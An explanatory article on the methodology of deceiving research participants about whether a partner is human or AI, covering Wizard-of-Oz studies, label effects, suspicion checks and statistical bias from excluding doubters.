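# Deception about who is human and who is AI in human-AI experiments

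## What it means to mislead participants about who acted

Experiments on human-AI interaction measure how people respond to artificial intelligence (AI), including whether they take its advice, cooperate with it or feel close to it. Many of the researchers who run these experiments give participants false information about who is acting. A participant may believe that a program is answering when a hidden person is typing, or that a partner is a fellow student when a language model, a program trained to produce text, writes every line.

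Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, staged conversations of this sort for 492 university students in Germany. A typical participant signed a consent form that described a conversation with another person, then spent 50 seconds in a virtual waiting room while a message said that the search for a partner of the same gender was under way. Participant and partner took turns answering questions from the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Some questions were small talk and others were personal, such as one about one's most treasured memory. Afterwards, the participant showed how close they felt to the partner by picking one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

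Participants had no live partner, and every reply they saw had been written before the session began. PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written some of the replies on behalf of six invented students, and six real students had written the rest in a laboratory. Random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds gave the impression that the partner was still writing. A false account like this, often supported by staging such as the waiting room, is called a cover story. The researchers disclosed the deception in an email two weeks after they finished collecting data. This email was the debriefing, the point at which researchers tell participants what they hid or misstated, and why.

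### Actual, stated and believed identity

Actual identity is whether a person or a machine produced the behaviour the participant encountered. Stated identity is what the experimenter told the participant about who was acting, if anything. Believed identity is who the participant thought was acting at the time. For a student who read PaLM 2's replies after the waiting room, the actual identity was a machine and the stated identity was a person. The believed identity was probably a person too, but six people in the first of the two studies expressed doubts about the live conversation, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis.

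Participants do not always believe what they are told about who is acting. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 adults played the board game Connect 4 alongside a robot that a hidden person always controlled. The robot told some participants that a human was controlling it, told others that it was fully autonomous, and told the rest nothing on the subject. Of the 20 who heard a claim either way, seven believed it, seven believed the opposite and six could not decide. The groups are far too small to give a general rate, but they show that researchers cannot assume participants believe what they are told.

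People also struggle to tell humans from AI through conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants worked in groups of three and then judged whether each teammate was human or AI. They called the AI teammates human 52% of the time and the human teammates human 56% of the time.

What participants are told about who they are talking to can affect them even if they do not believe it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots. They wrote more to the one introduced as a research assistant called Sam than to the one introduced as Chatbot D12, although most of them suspected that both were chatbots. Perhaps a human name is enough to prompt sociable habits.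 Participants may also have sensed what the experimenter hoped to see and acted accordingly, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics.

### False statements and omissions

Since belief is the participant's own, the experimenter's honesty depends on how stated identity compares with actual identity. There are six combinations.

| Actual identity | Stated identity: person | Stated identity: machine | Nothing said |
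|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Neither: two people, openly introduced | **False statement**: Wizard-of-Oz study, simulated AI | **Omission**: a person of unstated identity |
| **Machine** | **False statement**: pseudo-human partner | Neither: a working AI, openly introduced | **Omission**: a program of unstated identity |

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person secretly controls what participants take to be a machine. This lets researchers watch people use a technology before it has been built. The name comes from the novel whose wizard turns out to be a man working a machine behind a curtain. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) explains this origin and describes a study in which 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. A researcher who appeared to be observing from across the room steered it from a laptop.

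Simulated AI belongs in the same cell, but nobody needs to hide during the session. Researchers write the output in advance and tell participants it comes from an AI that does not exist. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues, who showed participants pictures of meals along with a supposed AI's suggestions for cutting the carbohydrates. The researchers had trained no model, because they wanted to control which errors the "AI" made and how often. Some studies fall between the two arrangements. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a hidden human assistant triggered recorded messages in a fixed order while participants thought an autonomous system was reasoning about moral dilemmas.

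A pseudo-human partner is a program presented to participants as another person, as PaLM 2 was in the opening case. The literature uses terms more loosely than the table does. Collins notes that designers often use "Wizard of Oz" for hand-written output with no live operator. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) is about language models taking over the wizard's role, and Nasir and colleagues mention an inverted "Oz of Wizard" method, in which researchers simulate the human to evaluate a robot. Some authors also use "Wizard of Oz" for a program that poses as a person, but here it always means a person who poses as a machine.

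The table covers only identity, so participants in a study marked "neither" can still have been told something false. When Kleinert and colleagues showed participants a real student's answers, they truthfully called the partner human, but the conversation was not live. The partner's name, home town and field of study were also fictional, generated by PaLM 2 and used in every group to keep the biographies alike. Collins describes another study whose participants worked with a real model and were told it was 85% accurate, when its accuracy on the test data was 66.5%.

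Silence about identity is harder to classify. According to *Deception in Experiments*, researchers across disciplines agree that lying about the identity of a confederate (someone who secretly works for the experimenter) counts as deception, while withholding information does not necessarily. No experimenter can tell participants everything, and revealing the hypothesis would spoil most studies. But Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, point out that people make default assumptions when they aren't told something, including that the other participants in an experiment are the other people in the room. If one of those participants is actually a program, an experimenter who says nothing has misled the others.

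Experimenters can use staging to steer what participants assume by default. *Beyond Words* (2025) tested whether human-like typing improves a chatbot, and did not tell participants whether each chat partner was a human or an AI. The researchers put a waiting room before the chat, partly because it made a human partner more believable. They said nothing false, but nobody needs to wait for a program, so the waiting room seems close to an outright lie. Economists generally forbid explicit deception because they hold that it damages other people's research. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban* argues that this reason, if it works at all, also counts against implicit deception. The "omission" cells therefore range from harmless silence to something very close to a false statement, depending on what participants would assume on their own.

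Judges in a Turing test can mistake a machine for a person without being misled by the experimenters. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then say which partner was the human. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a human-like persona. The experimenters had not deceived them, because the judges knew that one partner was a machine and that their task was to identify it. This knowledge also changes how judges behave. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) notes that they are alert for deception and concentrate on detecting it, as people in ordinary settings may not.

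A small change to the instructions turns such a game into a deception study. *Who are you?* (2026) adapted a game in which one player impersonates a particular author, so that an AI could secretly take that player's role. The researchers told two participants that they were playing together, when each was in a separate game. An ethics board had authorised the researchers to conceal the AI until the debriefing.

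### Why researchers do it

The most obvious experiment on whether people treat machines differently from people pairs some participants with a real person and others with a real machine, and tells everyone the truth. Its results are hard to interpret because real people and machines differ in many ways besides what they are. Some of these differences, such as appearance, can be confounds, which are factors that vary together with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that people rated artificial agents as clearly less likeable than human partners when the two differed in appearance, but that the difference was no longer statistically significant when their appearances matched.

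Researchers often give every participant the same partner and change only the instructions about who that partner is. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, report that 19 of the 20 studies in one meta-analysis of responses to computer-controlled characters did this with deceptive instructions. Such studies measure the label effect, which is the change in response caused by the partner's stated identity while its behaviour stays fixed. The behaviour effect is the change caused by how the partner acts while its stated identity stays fixed.

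A little notation shows why honest comparisons struggle to tell these apart. Let R(a, s) be the average response when the actual identity is a and the stated identity is s. Then

R(person, person) − R(machine, machine) = [R(person, person) − R(machine, person)] + [R(machine, person) − R(machine, machine)]

The left side is the honest comparison. On the right, the first bracket is a behaviour effect and the second is a label effect. Both contain R(machine, person), the response to a machine that the experimenter has called a person. The sum can also be split using R(person, machine), but this is the Wizard-of-Oz cell, in which the experimenter calls a person a machine. To measure the two effects separately, researchers must either use one of these cells, which both require a false statement, or devise a truthful design (one in which everything participants hear about identity is true) that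 can separate them.

In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, telling all participants the truth could have hidden two opposing effects. After the personal questions, participants who believed they had a human partner rated their closeness at 3.85 on average if a real student had written the replies and at 4.48 if PaLM 2 had. The published averages imply a figure of about 3.7 for each of the two groups told that their partner was an AI. A study with only truthful labels would have compared 3.85 with 3.7 and suggested that it hardly matters whether the partner is a human or an AI. That small difference can be split into a behaviour effect of about 0.6 in the AI's favour and a label effect of about 0.7 against it. However, across all four groups only the label effect was statistically significant (4.17 under the human label, 3.72 under the AI label), so it is plausible but not established that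 the two effects cancel out.

Participants wrote less to a partner they believed was an AI, about 182 words against 198. A live partner would have had less to respond to, so its behaviour would have changed with the label. Prewritten replies prevented this, but using them meant pretending that the conversation was live.

Label effects also vary with the setting. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) placed a bot in a group cooperation game and labelled it human for some players and AI for others. Any effect of the label on players' contributions was smaller than 5% of their endowment. But players received feedback only on the group as a whole, which made it hard to attribute any action to the bot. The label might matter more where people can see what each member does.

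Other researchers keep the label constant to isolate the effect of behaviour. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), researchers told all participants that the explanations they were rating came from an AI, including those that people had written, so that opinions about AI would not affect the comparison. Studies can also vary both the behaviour and the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), researchers independently varied the actual and stated authors of relationship advice, and predicted that readers' satisfaction would depend only on the actual author.

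All these designs depend on participants believing what they are told, so their beliefs about who they are facing can become a confound. Rubo and Neumann describe how this happens when the label varies. The experimenter lies in only one condition, and if participants there see through the lie, everyone in the study knows they are facing a machine. The two groups then behave alike, and the researcher may conclude that people treat machines as they treat humans.

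When behaviour varies, it can reveal the deception. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had people pose as chatbots and then ran a suspicion check, a question to find out whether participants doubted what they had been told. Thirteen participants (10.4%) had worked out that the chatbot was a person, mostly because it made a typing error or took too long to answer. Suppose a researcher compares a hidden person with a working program and introduces both as AI. The person's typing errors are part of the behaviour under study, but they also change what some participants believe about who is acting, so a difference in the ratings could come from the behaviour or from the belief.

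## How a false statement of identity can bias a result

An experimenter who introduces a program as a person controls the partner's actual identity (a) and stated identity (s), but not the identity participants believe it has (b). The average response R(a, s) therefore becomes R(a, s, b). Most researchers who vary the label want to know how b affects the response, or whether people treat the same partner differently when they believe it is a human rather than a machine. Since researchers can set s but not b, their results depend on how participants react to what they are told, and some will doubt it, play along with it or resent it.

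### Disbelief shrinks the difference

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people cooperate more with humans than with bots. Every partner is a program. The experimenter tells a random half of the participants that their partner is human and the other half that it is a bot. Everyone believes the "bot" label, but half of all participants are sceptics who would not believe the "human" label. The sceptics are also less cooperative in general.

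| | If they believe the partner is human | If they believe the partner is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting participants | 70% | 50% |
| Sceptics | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |

Suppose that believing the partner is human raises cooperation by 20 percentage points, for trusting participants and sceptics alike, and that half the participants are sceptics. Everyone who is told that the partner is a bot believes it, and this group cooperates 40% of the time on average (50% for the trusting half and 30% for the sceptics). In the group told that the partner is human, the trusting half cooperate 70% of the time, but the sceptics think they are facing a bot and still cooperate 30% of the time, so the average is 50%. The experimenter therefore observes a difference of 10 points, half the effect of belief.

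The 10 points correctly estimate the label effect, because they are the change that the experimenter's words produced. Statisticians call this the intent-to-treat effect and estimate it by keeping every participant in the group they started in. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, stress that random assignment is enough to estimate it. It is a mistake to read the 10 points as a measure of how much people's behaviour depends on whether they think they are dealing with a human.

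A smaller difference is also easier to miss. Detecting a difference of 10 points as reliably as one of 20 takes about four times as many participants, so a study designed to detect 20 may well find no statistically significant difference. If a fifth of the "bot" group suspected that their partner was really a person, that group's average would rise to 44% and the observed difference would fall further, to 6 points.

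When participants doubt only the "human" label, the two groups also differ in a way the experimenter did not intend, because only the "human" group includes people who think they have caught the experimenter lying. Thinking this may itself change how they respond, but the calculation so far assumes that they treat their partner as they would treat any bot. In the notation, it assumes that R(machine, person, machine) equals R(machine, machine, machine) for these people.

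### Playing along and taking offence

According to Rubo and Neumann, some participants who detect the deception treat the partner as a mindless thing, while others act as they think the experimenter expects. Suppose all the sceptics in the example play along and cooperate 50% of the time, as they would with a real person. The "human" group's average rises to 60%, and the experimenter observes a difference of 20 points. This happens to equal the true effect of belief, even though half the group did not believe the partner was human.

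Evidence on how strongly demand characteristics affect behaviour is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect. But the likely range for a new result ran from a fall of 0.46 to a rise of 0.89, so cues can also move responses away from the hypothesis. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that 2,254 online participants absorbed information about the hypothesis but behaved no differently in a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or a study of attitudes to groups. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence from an economist's perspective in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*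 and conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

These findings make it unlikely that demand characteristics explain most label effects. They do not rule out the problem in a particular study, partly because a participant who has just seen through a cover story is in a different position from one who was told the hypothesis. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) finds that researchers who study computers often leave demand characteristics uncontrolled, because they believe that computerised procedures are immune to some of an experimenter's influence and that the problem mainly affects subjective ratings.

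Other participants may be annoyed when they detect the deceit. Rubo and Neumann mention such negative emotional reactions but do not estimate how common or strong they are. If the sceptics in the example were offended enough to cooperate only 10% of the time, the "human" group would average 40%, the same as the "bot" group. The experimenter would see no difference, although every participant would have cooperated more with a partner they believed was human.

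Annoyed participants may also leave. In this example, their departure would exaggerate the effect of belief, whereas their angry behaviour hides it. If every sceptic in the "human" group quit before the end, only trusting participants would remain, and their average of 70% would exceed the "bot" group's 40% by 30 points.

### Dropping the doubters

After a suspicion check, many researchers exclude participants who doubted the cover story, on the seemingly sensible grounds that people who did not believe they were talking to a human cannot show how people respond to one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), for example, analysed only the believers in the condition that presented a chatbot as a person. In the invented experiment, dropping the sceptics from the "human" group has the same result as their quitting. The difference becomes 70 minus 40, or 30 points, which is 10 points above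 the effect of belief, whereas keeping everyone gave a figure 10 points below it.

The extra 10 points come from comparing different kinds of people:

70 − 40 = (70 − 50) + (50 − 40)

The first bracket is the effect of belief on trusting participants. The second is the difference between trusting participants and the average participant when both think they are facing a bot, which has nothing to do with belief in a human partner. Random assignment had removed this difference by giving both groups the same mix of people, but excluding sceptics from the "human" group brings it back. The experimenter can't fix this by dropping sceptics from the "bot" group as well, because people who would have doubted a human partner believe they are facing a bot when told so, and a suspicion check does not find them.

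Statisticians call this mistake conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting participants by, or adjusting for, something the treatment may have changed. Here the treatment is the label and the variable is suspicion. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give removing suspicious participants as one example. They found some form of the mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. About a quarter of the 75 articles dropped participants based on a post-treatment variable.

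The resulting bias can be large enough to reverse a finding. Montgomery and colleagues showed about 1,200 people a short biography of a judge. For some participants, it mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This reduced support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Participants then rated the judge's politics. Among those who rated her politics as close to their own, the same information appeared to increase support by 0.26 points. It had led people to see the judge as more conservative, so the participants in this group who had read it were more conservative than those who had not.

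The direction of the bias depends on who the sceptics are. If those in the cooperation example had been the more cooperative half, dropping them would have given 10 points rather than 30. Aronow and colleagues found a real case of such shrinkage when they repeated a survey experiment on American attitudes to nuclear weapons. The original researchers had dropped people who misremembered what they had read, which appears to have weakened their findings.

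Aronow and colleagues prove that excluding participants who fail the check can bias a result even when equal numbers fail in each condition, because different types of people may fail in each. For example, participants who doubt that a partner is human might use chatbots every day, while those who doubt that a partner is an AI might never have used one. Removing 10% from each group would then leave fewer experienced users in the first group than in the second.

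In experiments about identity, the number of participants who doubt what they were told often differs between conditions. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had students discuss which items would best help them survive in a desert. The students came in pairs and met briefly before going to separate rooms. The researchers then told some that they would discuss the items with each other and others that they would discuss them with a computer program, but everyone received replies from the same scripts. The researchers excluded ten students who doubted that they were talking to a person and two who doubted that they were talking to a computer, which left 130.

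Those who thought they had a human partner made an average of 11.9 remarks that were hostile or concerned the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and attempts to take charge, compared with 2.8 among those who thought they had a computer. A rough calculation suggests that the exclusions cannot explain much of this gap. If the two final groups were about the same size and all ten excluded doubters had made no such remarks, the average for the "human" label would still have been about 10.3. The same exclusions could easily have created or hidden a difference of one or two remarks, so such exclusions matter much more in studies that report small effects.

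Researchers can avoid the bias if they select participants before anyone hears a label. They could ask everyone in advance how much they trust what researchers tell them, then leave out the least trusting people from both groups. If the answers identified the sceptics perfectly, the comparison in the example would be 70 minus 50, the correct difference of 20 points for the people who remain. Real answers would identify the sceptics less well, and asking might make participants suspicious. Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring such variables beforehand but acknowledge that the questions can influence later answers.

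Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate the range of effects that the data allow for people who would believe either label. In the cooperation example, these are the trusting participants, who cooperate 70% of the time under the "human" label. Under the "bot" label, they are half of a group that averages 40%, but the researcher can't tell which half. If each participant makes a single choice, this half could include everyone who cooperated, for a rate of 80%, or no one who did, for a rate of 0%. The effect of belief on trusting participants could therefore be anything from −10 to +70 points. The data alone can't narrow this range, which is so wide that it is nearly useless, and its width shows roughly how much a researcher assumes by reporting the 30 points as a finding.

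### Dividing by the share who believed

The experimenter can get a narrower answer by keeping all the participants and also assuming that sceptics treat their partner as a bot under either label. Sceptics would then cooperate 30% of the time in both groups and contribute nothing to the observed difference. All 10 points must come from the half who believed the "human" label, so the true effect of belief is 10 / 0.5 = 20 points.

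This is a simple form of instrumental-variable analysis, a method for estimating the effect of something that researchers cannot assign by using something else that they can. The experimenter cannot assign beliefs but can assign labels at random, and the labels change some people's beliefs. If participants doubt both labels, the calculation becomes

effect of belief = (average response under "human" − average response under "bot") ÷ (share who believe "human" under "human" − share who believe "human" under "bot")

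The estimate applies only to people whose belief changes with the label. In the example, it matches the effect for everyone because belief has the same effect on sceptics as on others, but real sceptics might care less about whether their partner is human. The method also assumes that nobody believes the opposite of whatever they are told. And it magnifies chance error along with the effect. The margin of error doubles when half the participants believe the label and grows tenfold when a tenth do.

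The most doubtful assumption is that the label changes behaviour only by changing what participants believe, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. It fails if participants who doubt the label act as if they believed it or take offence. The invented experiment illustrates this failure while keeping the true effect of belief at 20 points throughout.

| What sceptics do under the "human" label | Difference with everyone kept | Difference with sceptics dropped | Difference divided by share who believed |
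|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the partner as a bot (30%) | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Play along (50%) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Take offence (10%) | 0 | 30 | 0 |

More generally, if the "human" label changes the sceptics' cooperation by d points without convincing them, the observed difference is 10 + d/2 and the corrected figure is 20 + d. Aronow and colleagues advise caution about the correction because researchers cannot check from the experiment's own data that d is zero, and usually cannot guarantee it through the design. There is some evidence that labels influence people who do not believe them, as may have happened with the chatbot called Sam.

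The correction also needs an accurate count of believers. Suppose three quarters of the "human" group believed the label and the observed difference was 15 points, but a badly worded suspicion check classed only half of the group as believers. Dividing 15 by 0.5 would give 30 points instead of the correct 20. Undercounting is a concern because, in several studies, participants who reported suspicion had behaved as if the deception had worked. They may have noticed nothing until a question about deception gave it away. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested this by admitting the deception to some participants before asking what they had suspected. The admission did not increase the suspicion they reported. Overreporting is therefore a less likely explanation for the earlier pattern, but the participants who reported suspicion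 could have had only mild doubts, or could have responded to a label they did not believe.

### Do people treat computers as social actors?

These problems affect the evidence for one of the best-known theories in the field, "computers are social actors" (CASA). In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed that people automatically apply social habits such as politeness to machines that give social cues, even though they know that machines have no feelings. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, and have not had time to develop a separate response to computers.

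The founding CASA experiment needed no false statement about who was acting. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how participants used a computer that taught them some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some rated its performance on the same machine and others on an identical one next door. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does, and participants likewise gave higher ratings on the same machine (5.6 against 4.5). Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Her explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. The original result may also have been due to chance, since each condition had only ten people. Or, as Heyselaar suggests, people today may assume that connected computers share what they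 type, and so may have been polite on both.

When people are polite to a computer, that does not show that they treat computers as they treat humans. Showing this requires a comparison with humans, which most researchers have made by labelling the same program sometimes as a human and sometimes as a computer. Rubo and Neumann discuss meta-analyses of studies with virtual characters, which found that participants reported a stronger sense of being with someone when told that a person controlled the character, but behaved much the same under both labels. This similarity does not necessarily mean that social behaviour is automatic and unaffected by what people know about their partner.

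Rubo and Neumann reply that equal behaviour supports the theory only if participants believed the cover story. If p is the share who believed it and D is the effect of belief on those people, the observed difference is p × D, provided that the label has no other effect. A result near zero could mean that D is small, as the theory predicts, or that few participants believed the cover story. They add that the self-reports could still have differed because of demand characteristics, since participants can easily give the expected answer on a questionnaire. Few studies have used standard checks of belief, so researchers often cannot tell which explanation is right.

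The same argument applies to Wizard-of-Oz studies. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants perform in front of a committee. In some versions, the committee consists of virtual characters, and experimenters tell participants that no human is present. In fact, the experimenters are listening from another room or from behind one-way glass and controlling the characters. If participants suspect this, their stress may be a response to the hidden people rather than to the virtual characters.

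The conclusion requires both that participants believe the cover story and that researchers measure something social. In Cyberball, a game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant, people feel bad even when they know the other players are programs. Rubo and Neumann point out that a common questionnaire for this game may partly record frustration at having nothing to do. People might feel equally frustrated by humans and by machines without regarding the machines as social beings.

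Disbelief on its own can shrink a difference between labels but cannot create one, so it threatens findings of equality more than findings of difference. The large gap that Shechtman and Horowitz found is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that people treat computers and humans alike, at least in conversation. But a difference between labels does not always count against that idea. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction with a computer but told some that they were dealing with its programmers. They were testing a rival explanation, that people are polite to computers because they are thinking of the programmer. If that were right, mentioning the programmer should have changed nothing. Participants responded differently under the two labels, which Sundar and Nass took as evidence that people respond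 to the computer itself. Disbelief would have made that difference harder to find, though demand characteristics could have helped to produce it.

Rubo and Neumann recommend that researchers avoid deceptive cover stories where they can. They acknowledge the main defence, that some questions require identical stimuli under different labels. But they argue that truthful comparisons of real people with real machines are not inferior, because they capture how people think in the situations where they actually meet each kind of partner. They suggest, for example, comparing anonymous records of how people deal with service robots and with human staff.

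Their answer does not fully meet the defence, because observing people in a natural setting does not separate the effect of the label from the effect of behaviour. But the defence also overstates what the method can do. Showing participants identical stimuli under different labels tests the effect of their beliefs only if they believe the labels, so a researcher who relies on this argument should measure belief in every condition and report the result for all participants as well as any corrected figure. Often the research question does not require deception. A hospital deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot or a nurse needs to know how patients respond to each when they know which one they have, so differences in behaviour between the chatbot and the nurse are part of the answer.

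Better technology has weakened another reason for deception. Early programs were too crude to provoke social reactions on their own, so researchers sometimes claimed that a person was controlling them. Rubo and Neumann argue that today's chatbots may be realistic enough to provoke these reactions even when participants are told they are talking to an AI. Researchers could then study social responses to AI without a cover story, but they would not learn how the same words would have affected someone who thought a person had written them.

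## People and scripts presented as AI

Researchers began passing people off as machines because the machines they wanted to study did not exist. The practice predates the name "Wizard of Oz", which Porcheron and colleagues trace to 1982. Pettersson and Wik (2014) start their survey of examples in 1971.

J. F. Kelley, who introduced the name, wanted to build a calendar program that business people with no computing experience could use by typing ordinary English. At first he had no program that understood English, so a hidden experimenter recoded each request and entered it into a real database. Kelley used these requests to write a language processor, and the experimenter then worked alongside it. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) reports that the program responded correctly to between 86% and 97% of requests.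 Its users had received only a two-page overview and a five-minute introduction to the keyboard and display.

At about the same time, John Gould and colleagues simulated a "listening typewriter", a machine that would type whatever people dictated, to find out whether anyone would want one. A hidden operator helped Good, Whiteside and colleagues develop software, and they hoped each round of changes would leave the operator less to do.

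In projects like Kelley's, the deception was temporary. If the simulation gave designers a false idea of what users would type, they found out when the real program failed. Psychologists and robotics researchers later adopted the method to study people's attitudes and feelings towards machines. Their studies produce findings about people, and often nobody builds the machine, so a mistake in the simulation can remain in the findings.

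### Running a session

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues asked participants to plan a holiday with the help of a travel bot, which was always played by one of five customer-support workers. The researchers had hired the workers online and trained them in practice conversations. They told each participant that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, except for a control group, which heard no comparison.

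These wizards followed rules that made them resemble a program. They wrote in an emotionally neutral tone, used templates for common exchanges and searched a small database of hotels and flights that the researchers had made up. If several hotels matched a request, they listed all of them in database order. If the database could not answer a question, they replied that they did not have the information.

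A spoken conversation needs more staging. In *Vero* (2022), Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues had teams work over video calls with a supposed AI teammate called Vero. The confederate playing Vero covered the laptop's camera and switched between five animated backgrounds, which showed Vero floating, nodding, vibrating as it spoke, jumping to request a turn, or waving. The confederates used their own voices because computer-generated speech had made the conversation slow and unnatural. An introductory video presented Vero as highly classified, which explained why participants had never heard of it, and as having several voices and accents, which explained why it sounded like a different person in each team.

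The wizard also needs a plan for each thing a participant might do. When Porcheron and colleagues studied spoken commands to a robot vacuum cleaner, their protocol for one task required the wizard to start the robot, wait for the participant to interrupt it, stop it and play a spoken reply. The next step depended on whether the participant had sent the robot home or to another patch of dirt. The researchers kept a second, identical robot ready in case the first failed.

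Delays are hard to avoid because people read, search and type more slowly than programs do. Timing accounted for about a quarter of the problems that Vero's confederates reported. To give them more time, their script included a line in which Vero asked for a second to think.

Some wizards make mistakes on purpose. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, wanted examples of customers becoming pleased or angry with a chatbot. Eight student workers played the chatbot in 2,148 written conversations, and the software told them whether to leave each customer in a positive, neutral or negative mood. To produce a negative mood, the workers could pretend to misunderstand the customer, refuse to cooperate or reply with irony. The researchers included these replies because real chatbots sometimes make similar mistakes.

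Most sessions end with a suspicion check and a debriefing. The three studies with text or voice conversations asked about suspicion in different ways.

| Study | Who played the AI | What limited their replies | Participants who doubted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | 5 hired customer-support workers | Templates and a fixed database | 13 of 153, when asked how the system worked |
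| Hohenstein and colleagues | 23 confederates | A script with stock phrases for unexpected questions | 14 of 168, when asked to choose between "a technology", "a human" and "other" |
| Labat and colleagues | 8 student workers | Free wording, but wizards had to label the strategy behind each message | 47 of 179, when asked how far they had realised it was a human |

Khadpe and colleagues report excluding 10.4% of participants for doubting that they were talking to an AI, which is 13 out of the 125 participants their plan required. Since 140 people remained after the exclusions, the share was nearer 8.5% (13 of 153). Excluding the doubters may have biased the comparison, because someone who expects a toddler-like AI has more reason to be surprised by fluent replies.

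The rate was much higher in the study by Labat and colleagues, where 26% strongly suspected or were certain they had been talking to a person and another 30% had a slight suspicion. Participants had twelve conversations over about an hour and a half, which gave them many chances to notice something odd. The wizards also wrote freely, and labelling each message may have slowed them down. Participants mentioned uneven response times, spelling mistakes, sarcasm, humour, emojis and empathy, and a few said the wizard had accidentally revealed being human.

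The researchers collected these conversations before the release of ChatGPT. People who have used recent chatbots would probably no longer take humour or empathy as signs of a human, though they might still notice a typing error or a long pause.

Most participants believed Vero was a technology, partly because its abilities were limited. Many of them compared it to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, or mentioned its narrow knowledge and canned answers. Hohenstein and colleagues conclude that their method works regardless of people's attitudes to technology, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the participants they classed as ready for new technology, 13% thought Vero was human, compared with 6% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 doubters the test could have missed a real difference.

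All three groups of researchers revealed the deception afterwards. Hohenstein and colleagues met each team to answer questions and let participants withdraw. Labat and colleagues sent a second information letter and gave people seven days to withdraw their data.

### How the wizard affects the result

*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI) published between 2001 and 2011. Wizards handled the robot's side of spoken communication in 72.2% of them and non-verbal behaviour in 48.1%. Researchers restricted what the wizard could make the robot say or do in 90.7% of the experiments. In only 11% did they restrict what the wizard could recognise, such as words or gestures that a real robot might have missed.

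Most of these studies therefore tested a robot that sounded like a machine but understood speech as well as a person. One participant in the vacuum-cleaner study hesitated for several seconds and then told the robot, with the intonation of a question, to move forward and clean. The wizard understood, but a speech recogniser of the time might have failed. People who never have to repeat themselves may enjoy the conversation more, and trust the machine more, than they would with a real machine.

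The finding can even depend on the wizard's ability. In the travel study, people who heard the bot described as less competent, with a word such as "toddler", were more willing to keep using it than people who heard it described as highly competent (4.25 against 3.42 on a five-point scale). Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between the low expectations and the competent human service that followed. A bot that performed as badly as its description suggested would not have pleasantly surprised anyone. The researchers used human wizards so that the result would still apply as AI improved. This choice looks better now that language models can handle such conversations, but it means the finding is about capable systems.

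Wizards also differ from one another and from one session to the next. If the friendliest wizard handles most sessions in one condition, the researcher may mistake that person's manner for an effect of the condition. Khadpe and colleagues gave wizards a new random condition for each participant, so that differences between wizards added noise without favouring any description.

They also kept the wizards from knowing which description the participant had read. Otherwise, a wizard who knows the hypothesis may reply a little faster or more warmly in the condition that is expected to do well. Researchers can hide the condition only if the wizard does not have to act differently in each one. The students in the customer-service study, for example, had to know which mood to aim for. Even when the wizard does not know the condition, the label can affect the wizard's behaviour indirectly, because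 a participant may write more rudely to a "toddler" than to a "professional" and the wizard can react to that.

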